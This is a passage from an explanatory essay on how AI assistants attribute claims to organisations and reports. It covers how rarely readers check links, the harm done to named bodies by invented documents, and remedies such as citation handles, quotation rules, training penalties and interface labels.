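The experiments probably overstate how often people check sources in everyday use. Kim and colleagues told participants that they could click the links and asked them not to search elsewhere, so the links were the only way to check the answer to a hard question. Still, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. Pew recorded ordinary browsing, where many searches are trivial and people may only want a summary.

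Hovering over a citation is a weak form of checking because it is easier than clicking and shows only an address. Some hovering may also be accidental. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 58 per cent of people who saw five citations hovered over at least one, compared with 25 per cent of those who saw a single citation, but the mouse is also more likely to pass over a citation by chance when there are five.

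The same experiment found that people who checked citations trusted the answers less. The researchers didn't assign anyone to check, so this doesn't show that checking lowered trust, although the paper's abstract makes it sound that way by describing a decrease in trust when participants checked. The researchers expected doubtful people to check more, following the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. Checking didn't seem to have a lasting effect either, since people who found a random link rated the next few answers no lower than before.

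None of these figures covers a name without a link. To check "according to a 2023 UNEP report", a reader has to leave the conversation, search for the report and work out which edition the assistant meant. If only about one visit in a hundred leads to a click on a displayed link, presumably an even smaller share of readers does all this.

### Is an empty panel a warning?

Some people do react to missing links. In written comments at the end of Kim and colleagues' experiment, one participant called the lack of links "a red flag", and 29 said they had given a different answer from Theta's when it offered no sources. People wrote a follow-up question for 71 per cent of the correct answers that came without an explanation or links, compared with 34 per cent of those with links.

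This suspicion did not help them find the errors. Averaged over answers with and without explanations, removing the links lowered agreement with correct answers from 77 to 73 per cent and raised agreement with wrong ones from 73 to 81 per cent. Without a link, participants did not have the page that would have shown them Theta's mistake. Several said they had to rely on intuition, which was a poor guide because the questions had been chosen for being counterintuitive.

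The design also made missing links easy to notice, because every participant saw links on four answers and none on the other four. Someone whose assistant rarely shows sources lacks that contrast and may think an empty panel is normal. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 16 people using ChatGPT to answer questions rarely asked for sources until the researchers suggested it.

A reader who notices the empty panel and understands it still has to decide how much it matters. That depends on how common false attributions are overall, as it does with a detector's flags.

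Suppose 90 per cent of attributions are sound, and the panel is empty for 30 per cent of the sound ones and 60 per cent of the false ones. Of 100 attributions, 33 would then have an empty panel, 27 of them sound and 6 false. An empty panel would be a useful warning, since it raises the chance that an attribution is false from 10 to 18 per cent, but a reader who rejected every attribution with an empty panel would be wrong about 82 per cent of the time. These shares are invented for the example, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for any assistant.

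None of these experiments showed people an empty panel. Li and Aral removed the references without leaving a visible gap, and Theta's answers without links simply ended. The experiments also didn't compare a named agency that had a link with the same agency without one. The claim that an unbacked name raises trust and an empty panel fails to correct it is therefore an inference from related results.

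An experiment could test it directly. Researchers would take a set of claims, some true and some false, and show each person one of six versions of the answer. The claim would either begin "According to the UN Environment Programme" or name nobody. Beside it, the reader would see no panel, an empty panel, or a panel with a link to a page that covers the claim. The two most useful measurements would be

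N = T(name, empty) − T(no name, empty)

W = T(name, no panel) − T(name, empty)

where T is average trust. N shows how much the name adds when the panel is visibly empty, and W shows how much trust the empty panel removes. If N is clearly positive and W is close to zero, the argument holds. If W is large, readers already treat the panel as a warning, and the researchers could compare its size for true and false claims to see whether the warning helps.

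Afterwards, the researchers would ask participants whether the panel had listed any sources. A small W among people who hadn't noticed that the panel was empty would suggest a design problem. Among people who had noticed, it would suggest that they didn't know what an empty panel meant.

The experiment would need about 2,600 people in each group, or nearly 16,000 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting N. This assumes that each person rates one answer, that N equals the 0.091-point effect of references in Li and Aral's study, and that ratings vary as much as they did there. Asking each person to rate several answers would reduce the number of people needed, but not in proportion to the number of ratings, because ratings by the same person are correlated.

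### What happens to the organisation named

An assistant that credits a false claim to a real organisation can also damage that organisation. The reader may blame the organisation for the error, or ask it for a document it never published.

In *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025), a companion to the EBU's test of news answers, the BBC found that when people see errors in an AI news summary, they blame the news provider as well as the company that built the assistant, even if the assistant introduced the error. The research doesn't establish how far their trust in a broadcaster falls after they see a real mistake, or how long the loss lasts.

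Readers may blame a broadcaster more easily than a body like UNEP, because assistants usually present a news summary as a version of the broadcaster's own story. But official bodies are also at risk, since an assistant can credit them with decisions as well as figures. Oliveira and colleagues asked several chatbots about a "UNESCO Charter on AI Education", which doesn't exist. Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, replied that UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, had adopted the charter in May 2025, and listed the changes the charter made. A teacher who believed this might try to comply with rules that UNESCO never wrote, or criticise UNESCO for them.

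Gemini correctly replied that the charter did not exist, but then listed changes that UNESCO had supposedly made in the same field. None of the three evaluators objected. In both cases the question supplied the false title, so the chatbots accepted an invented document rather than inventing one unprompted.

Requests for non-existent documents are already a problem for archives. The International Committee of the Red Cross has published a notice warning that ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and similar tools may invent archive references, including catalogue numbers and descriptions of documents. It also tells researchers that failing to find a reference doesn't mean the organisation is withholding information.

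Trust experiments don't measure that last harm. When a researcher has a precise catalogue number but no matching file, the obvious explanations are that the reference is wrong or that the archive is hiding something. A more convincing invented reference makes the second explanation more plausible. Staff can rarely settle the matter at once, because they have to search for the file before they can say it never existed.

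## What reduces it, and what does each remedy cost?

A developer can prevent the model from writing its own links, which stops the assistant from linking to pages it never retrieved. Names in a sentence are harder to control, and researchers have tested most remedies on links, document titles or quotations instead.

### Citing by handle

The usual method is to give each retrieved page a short code, called a handle. The model writes the handle after a claim, and software turns it into a link. A handle that matches no retrieved page can't become a link, so the software can remove it or have the model answer again.

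In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) used handles to study how search assistants divide credit among pages that support the same fact. They told GPT-5.4 to cite every factual sentence, to use only the handles of pages it had been given, and to say what was missing instead of guessing if those pages were insufficient. In the main experiment, all 452 of GPT-5.4's answers contained at least one valid handle. A Grok model needed a follow-up message for 121 of 219 answers.

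That message told Grok to keep the substance of its draft and add handles from the search results, which could easily produce post-rationalised citations.

The experiment had no comparison group without handles, so it can't show how many invented sources they prevent. The software can check whether a link's handle is on the list, but it doesn't check the organisations named in the text. If the assistant writes "According to UNEP, households waste 631 million tonnes of food a year" and adds the handle of a newspaper article, the software finds a valid handle and links to the newspaper.

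Blocking the names of organisations whose pages the assistant hasn't opened would also block legitimate mentions, since the newspaper article may quote UNEP or the user may have asked about it. Alternatively, the model could write a placeholder, which the software replaces with the name of the linked page's publisher. The name would then always match the link, but UNEP's figure would be credited to the newspaper. There doesn't seem to be a published test of this design.

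Handles also leave the model to choose between retrieved pages. A valid handle shows that a page was available, but whether the model cites it depends partly on layout and chance. When Selvam and Ghosh rewrote a page with headings and lists, it received on average 0.50 more citations per answer than a version in continuous prose, although the wording also differed somewhat. In a repeat of 30 cases with identical inputs, 15 per cent of the decisions about whether to cite a page changed.

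### Requiring a quotation

A stricter rule requires the model to quote a passage that supports each claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verifiable by Construction* with 14 models and 222 synthetic clinical questions. Each model received relevant sections from four guidelines by the American Heart Association and the American Diabetes Association. It had to follow every claim with a section's handle and a short verbatim quotation.

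Software checked whether the quotation appeared in the section, allowing for ellipses and small formatting differences. A language model then judged whether the quotation supported every detail of the claim. Its judgments agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 70 cases (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81).

The table shows results for seven of the models. For the last column, a language model also looked for missing evidence elsewhere in the sections each model had read.

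| Model | Claims with a verbatim quotation (%) | Claims the quotation fully supports (%) | Claims the quotation or the sections fully support (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

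Most models copied accurately but quoted too little. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should take low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation it used as support included the dose and the purpose but not the 12 weeks. Longer claims had more unsupported details, but claim length explains only part of the difference between models. Telling the models that quotations must support every point helped most of them to varying degrees, but a gap remained.

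The last column suggests that the text the models had read contained the evidence for many claims, but it doesn't show that the models took the claims from that text.

These conditions were favourable because a language model wrote the questions from the guidelines, so the guidelines should have contained the answers. Zhang and colleagues caution that results could be worse when the evidence is missing. All the text also came from two organisations, which probably made the models less likely to name any others. A quotation rule makes a claim quicker to check but, like a handle, doesn't control which organisation the sentence names.

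### Penalising invented evidence in training

Instead of checking each answer afterwards, developers can make invented evidence unprofitable during training. *TRACER* trains a model to attach a record to every sentence, giving the tool call that supplied the evidence, the evidence itself and how it supports the sentence. A checker examines the records, and the reward for the whole answer is

R = A · T · (w₀ + w₁E)

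where A is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and T is 1 only if every record passes. E is the share of tool calls that supplied cited evidence, which discourages pointless searching, and w₀ and w₁ are weights. A correct answer with one invented record earns nothing.

The project applied this to Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that handles images and text. The measure of traceable answers rose from 77.5 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning to 93.6 per cent after training with the reward, and accuracy rose from 73.6 to 78.2 per cent. The main burden was preparing the data. The developers discarded about 40 per cent of 23,655 candidate examples because the answers or records failed their checks.

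However, an answer of "I don't know" earns zero under this reward, because A is 0. A wrong answer also earns zero, so the model loses nothing by guessing. To make abstaining worthwhile, a developer would have to penalise wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks.

A model that abstains when unsure also withholds some correct sources. Suppose it could name a source for 100 claims, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right. If a penalty for wrong names makes it name a source only when it is at least 75 per cent sure, it will name none, avoiding about 40 wrong names and losing about 60 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong name does.

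### Teaching a model where it learned a fact

A model would have less need to guess if it could identify the sources it was trained on. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to train a model with 1.1 billion parameters to do this. They created 100,000 short documents about fictional people and gave each document an identifier made from the people's surnames. For example, a document about Austin, Brown, Johnston and Goodwin was called "bro-goo-aus-joh".

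Researchers trained a model on a set of documents, then used half of them to teach it to answer questions with citations and tested it on questions about the other half. When the training text repeated each document's identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8 per cent of the test questions correctly. When its answer was right, its first choice of document was correct 47.3 per cent of the time.

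The software allowed only identifiers that existed, so every wrong citation pointed to a real document. Such constraints replace invented sources with misattributed ones, which can be harder to notice.

Repeating the identifiers increased the training text by about 80 per cent and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Putting the identifier only at the start or end of a document avoided most of the extra text, but the model then associated it with the whole document instead of with individual facts, and did poorly on the test. The model did better when the researchers also trained it to recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier, but this made its answers longer.

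Real documents proved harder. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and invented documents that the model could not have seen before. It compared two ways of teaching the titles. Passive indexing puts the title after the text. Active indexing adds synthetic exercises in which the model recalls facts when given a title and gives the titles that support a set of facts.

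The table shows citation precision, the percentage of citations that the researchers' tests accepted, for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

| Source of the answers | No indexing (%) | Passive indexing (%) | Active indexing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 |
| Web pages | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 |
| Scientific papers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 |
| Invented documents | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 |

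Active indexing was a large improvement, but even in the best result in the table, about two in three citations failed the test. For scientific papers and invented documents, the test accepted only one reference document per question, so it may have rejected others that also supported the answer.

GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 23.0 per cent on Wikipedia and zero on web pages and scientific papers. The zero for web pages is not very informative, because many pages lacked usable titles and Huang and colleagues had a language model create new ones, which GPT-4.1 could not have learned. The zero for scientific papers is more informative, because GPT-4.1's answers scored 93.0 per cent for accuracy but cited none of the expected papers.

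Recognising a document was much easier than citing it. In a separate test on the invented documents, a model with active indexing gave the right title 95.2 per cent of the time when it saw the full text, but 54.2 per cent of the time when it saw only the question and its own answer.

The method added 2.75 billion tokens of synthetic text to a collection of 390 million tokens, about seven times the original amount. This text has to be added only once, whereas a comparable retrieval system used about 130 times as many input tokens for every question. Citing from memory worked better than citing retrieved pages when retrieval was poor, but worse when retrieval was good. Systems that combined the two generally did best.

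This training could in principle teach a model that the 631 million figure comes from the *Food Waste Index Report 2024*. But the decoding limit applied only to titles in the citations, so the model could still name any source in its sentences. Even a correct citation would name a report the model had not retrieved.

### Asking for an answer "according to" a source

A cheaper idea is to name the source in the prompt. Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, added phrases such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to questions and measured how much of the answer appeared word for word in Wikipedia. Their score for an answer Y and a collection of text C is

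QUIP(Y; C) = (25-character sequences in Y that also occur in C) / (all 25-character sequences in Y)

Real Wikipedia articles scored 99.9 per cent, and random documents from a mixed collection scored 17 per cent. Across the models tested, the best prompt raised the score by 5 to 105 per cent in relative terms. ChatGPT's gain was small. On one set of search questions, "Answer according to Wikipedia" raised its score from 32.8 to 34.3 per cent and its accuracy from 32.9 to 34.8 per cent.

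Another phrase, "I found some results for that on Wikipedia. Here's a direct quote:", worked less well. Nobody had searched for anything. The answers' overlap with Wikipedia rose slightly, to 33.8 per cent, but accuracy fell to 27.6 per cent. The phrase may have encouraged the model to produce something that looked like a quotation instead of a short answer.

Weller and colleagues also read 50 answers from each quarter of the scale and found hallucinations in 20 per cent of those with the least overlap and 6 per cent of those with the most. But a high score doesn't mean that a named source is right, because 25 characters is only about five words, and an answer can combine fragments from several articles into a statement that none of them makes.

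In a later experiment, the prompt again had a small effect and training had a much larger one. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, had Llama 2 7B write several answers to each question, ranked them by their overlap with Wikipedia and trained the model to produce answers more like the higher-ranked ones. The prompt raised the overlap from 34.9 to 36.2 per cent and made the answers about 12 per cent longer. Training raised it to 54.5 per cent with almost no change in length. On questions unlike those used in training, the trained model still quoted more, but its answers matched the reference answers slightly less well.

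Mao and colleagues found that "According to" made GPT-4o-mini hallucinate more, but their prompts attached a source to a false statement, which gave the model a reason to accept it. The prompts in the results above left the question open and named a collection that the model had probably seen in training. A user who asks for an answer according to UNEP is closer to the second case, but UNEP's reports make up far less of the training text than Wikipedia does, so the benefit may well be smaller. The request also makes it almost certain that the answer will seem to have UNEP's backing.

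### Telling the reader

An interface can show readers whether the model searched the web, without any change to the model itself. The simplest way is a label such as "Written without a web search". The software should set the label according to whether the search tool ran. If it relied on an empty source panel, it would mislabel answers that used a search but lost their metadata. When the record is incomplete, a separate label saying so would be more honest than guessing whether a search took place.

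The label is very easy to produce, but it would appear on many harmless answers, and readers may learn to ignore it. It also applies to a whole answer, so it can't help when an assistant searches and then adds a name from memory.

Marking individual names would be more precise. In the food-waste briefing with eight attributions, software could underline the three organisations whose pages the assistant never opened. The label could read "No page from this organisation was opened", which can be checked against the log. Readers might take "unverified" to mean that the claim is false. The software would sometimes mark a sound attribution because it missed an abbreviation. Readers might also trust unmarked names too much, since the lack of a mark shows only that the assistant opened a page from that organisation.

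Both labels need a reliable record, which a standard retrieval trace could provide. Software such as LangSmith, Langfuse and Phoenix can already record searches, retrieved pages and citations as one linked sequence. If every company gave each page a stable identifier and passed it through to the final response, auditors could compare assistants on equal terms. An identifier computed from a page's address would let them confirm which page was retrieved without copying its text. They could check names as well as links only if the trace also recorded each page's publisher.

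The obstacles are mainly commercial. A complete trace would show publishers how often an assistant uses their work, and they could use those figures to demand payment. Google has particular reason to hesitate, because it runs both a dominant search engine and a leading family of models. Even with a common format, a company could still leave things out of its log.

### Should a model name sources from memory at all?

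The strictest policy is to let an assistant name an organisation or report only after retrieving the relevant page. The main reason for this is that readers take "according to" to mean that someone consulted the source, and a model working from memory hasn't. The rule is simple to state, and anyone with a complete log can check whether an assistant followed it. It also adds little work when a search tool is available, since the assistant can, for example, look for UNEP's page before crediting UNEP.

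Supporters of this policy have good reason to distrust warnings. A user who copies the food-waste figure into a report may keep "UNEP" but drop "from memory, not checked", so the next reader sees an ordinary attribution. Some of the harm falls on people who never used the assistant, such as archive staff searching for files that don't exist.

The objection to removing the name is that the claim remains. Without a search tool, the assistant would still produce the figure of 631 million tonnes from memory, but the reader would have no hint of where to check it. In the food-waste answer, the remembered name leads to the right publisher even though the year is wrong.

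Huang and colleagues argue that citing from memory is practical because it still works when search fails or the user has turned it off. They also suggest that it could help trace answers to training data, which European rules on AI transparency make more pressing. Khalifa and colleagues argue that users need sources because models learn from web text that is often inaccurate or out of date. Banning citation from memory also raises a question of fairness, since the models in the McGill audit rarely credited anyone when answering from memory, and a ban would remove the little credit they gave.

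Neither policy would allow the original sentence. "According to a 2023 report by the UN Environment Programme" implies that the assistant consulted a report, and it gives the wrong year. People who defend naming sources from memory would accept something closer to "I recall a figure of about 631 million tonnes, probably from the UN Environment Programme, but I haven't looked it up."

Whether that version is better than no name depends on how often the name is right and what happens when it is wrong. If p is the chance that the name leads to a supporting source, b is the benefit when it does and c is the cost when it doesn't, naming the source is worthwhile when

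p > c / (b + c)

In the main tests by Huang and colleagues, the best precision was 32.6 per cent. At that rate, naming a source helps on balance only if a right name does about twice as much good as a wrong one does harm. In a separate test on the invented documents alone, precision reached 46.7 per cent, so the good would have to be only slightly greater than the harm. Either condition seems reasonable for a reader who loses a minute on a failed search, but not for a lawyer who puts the source in a court filing. Both figures come from small models citing document titles. Models probably recall the publisher of a well-known statistic more reliably than the exact report, which favours naming UNEP without the year.
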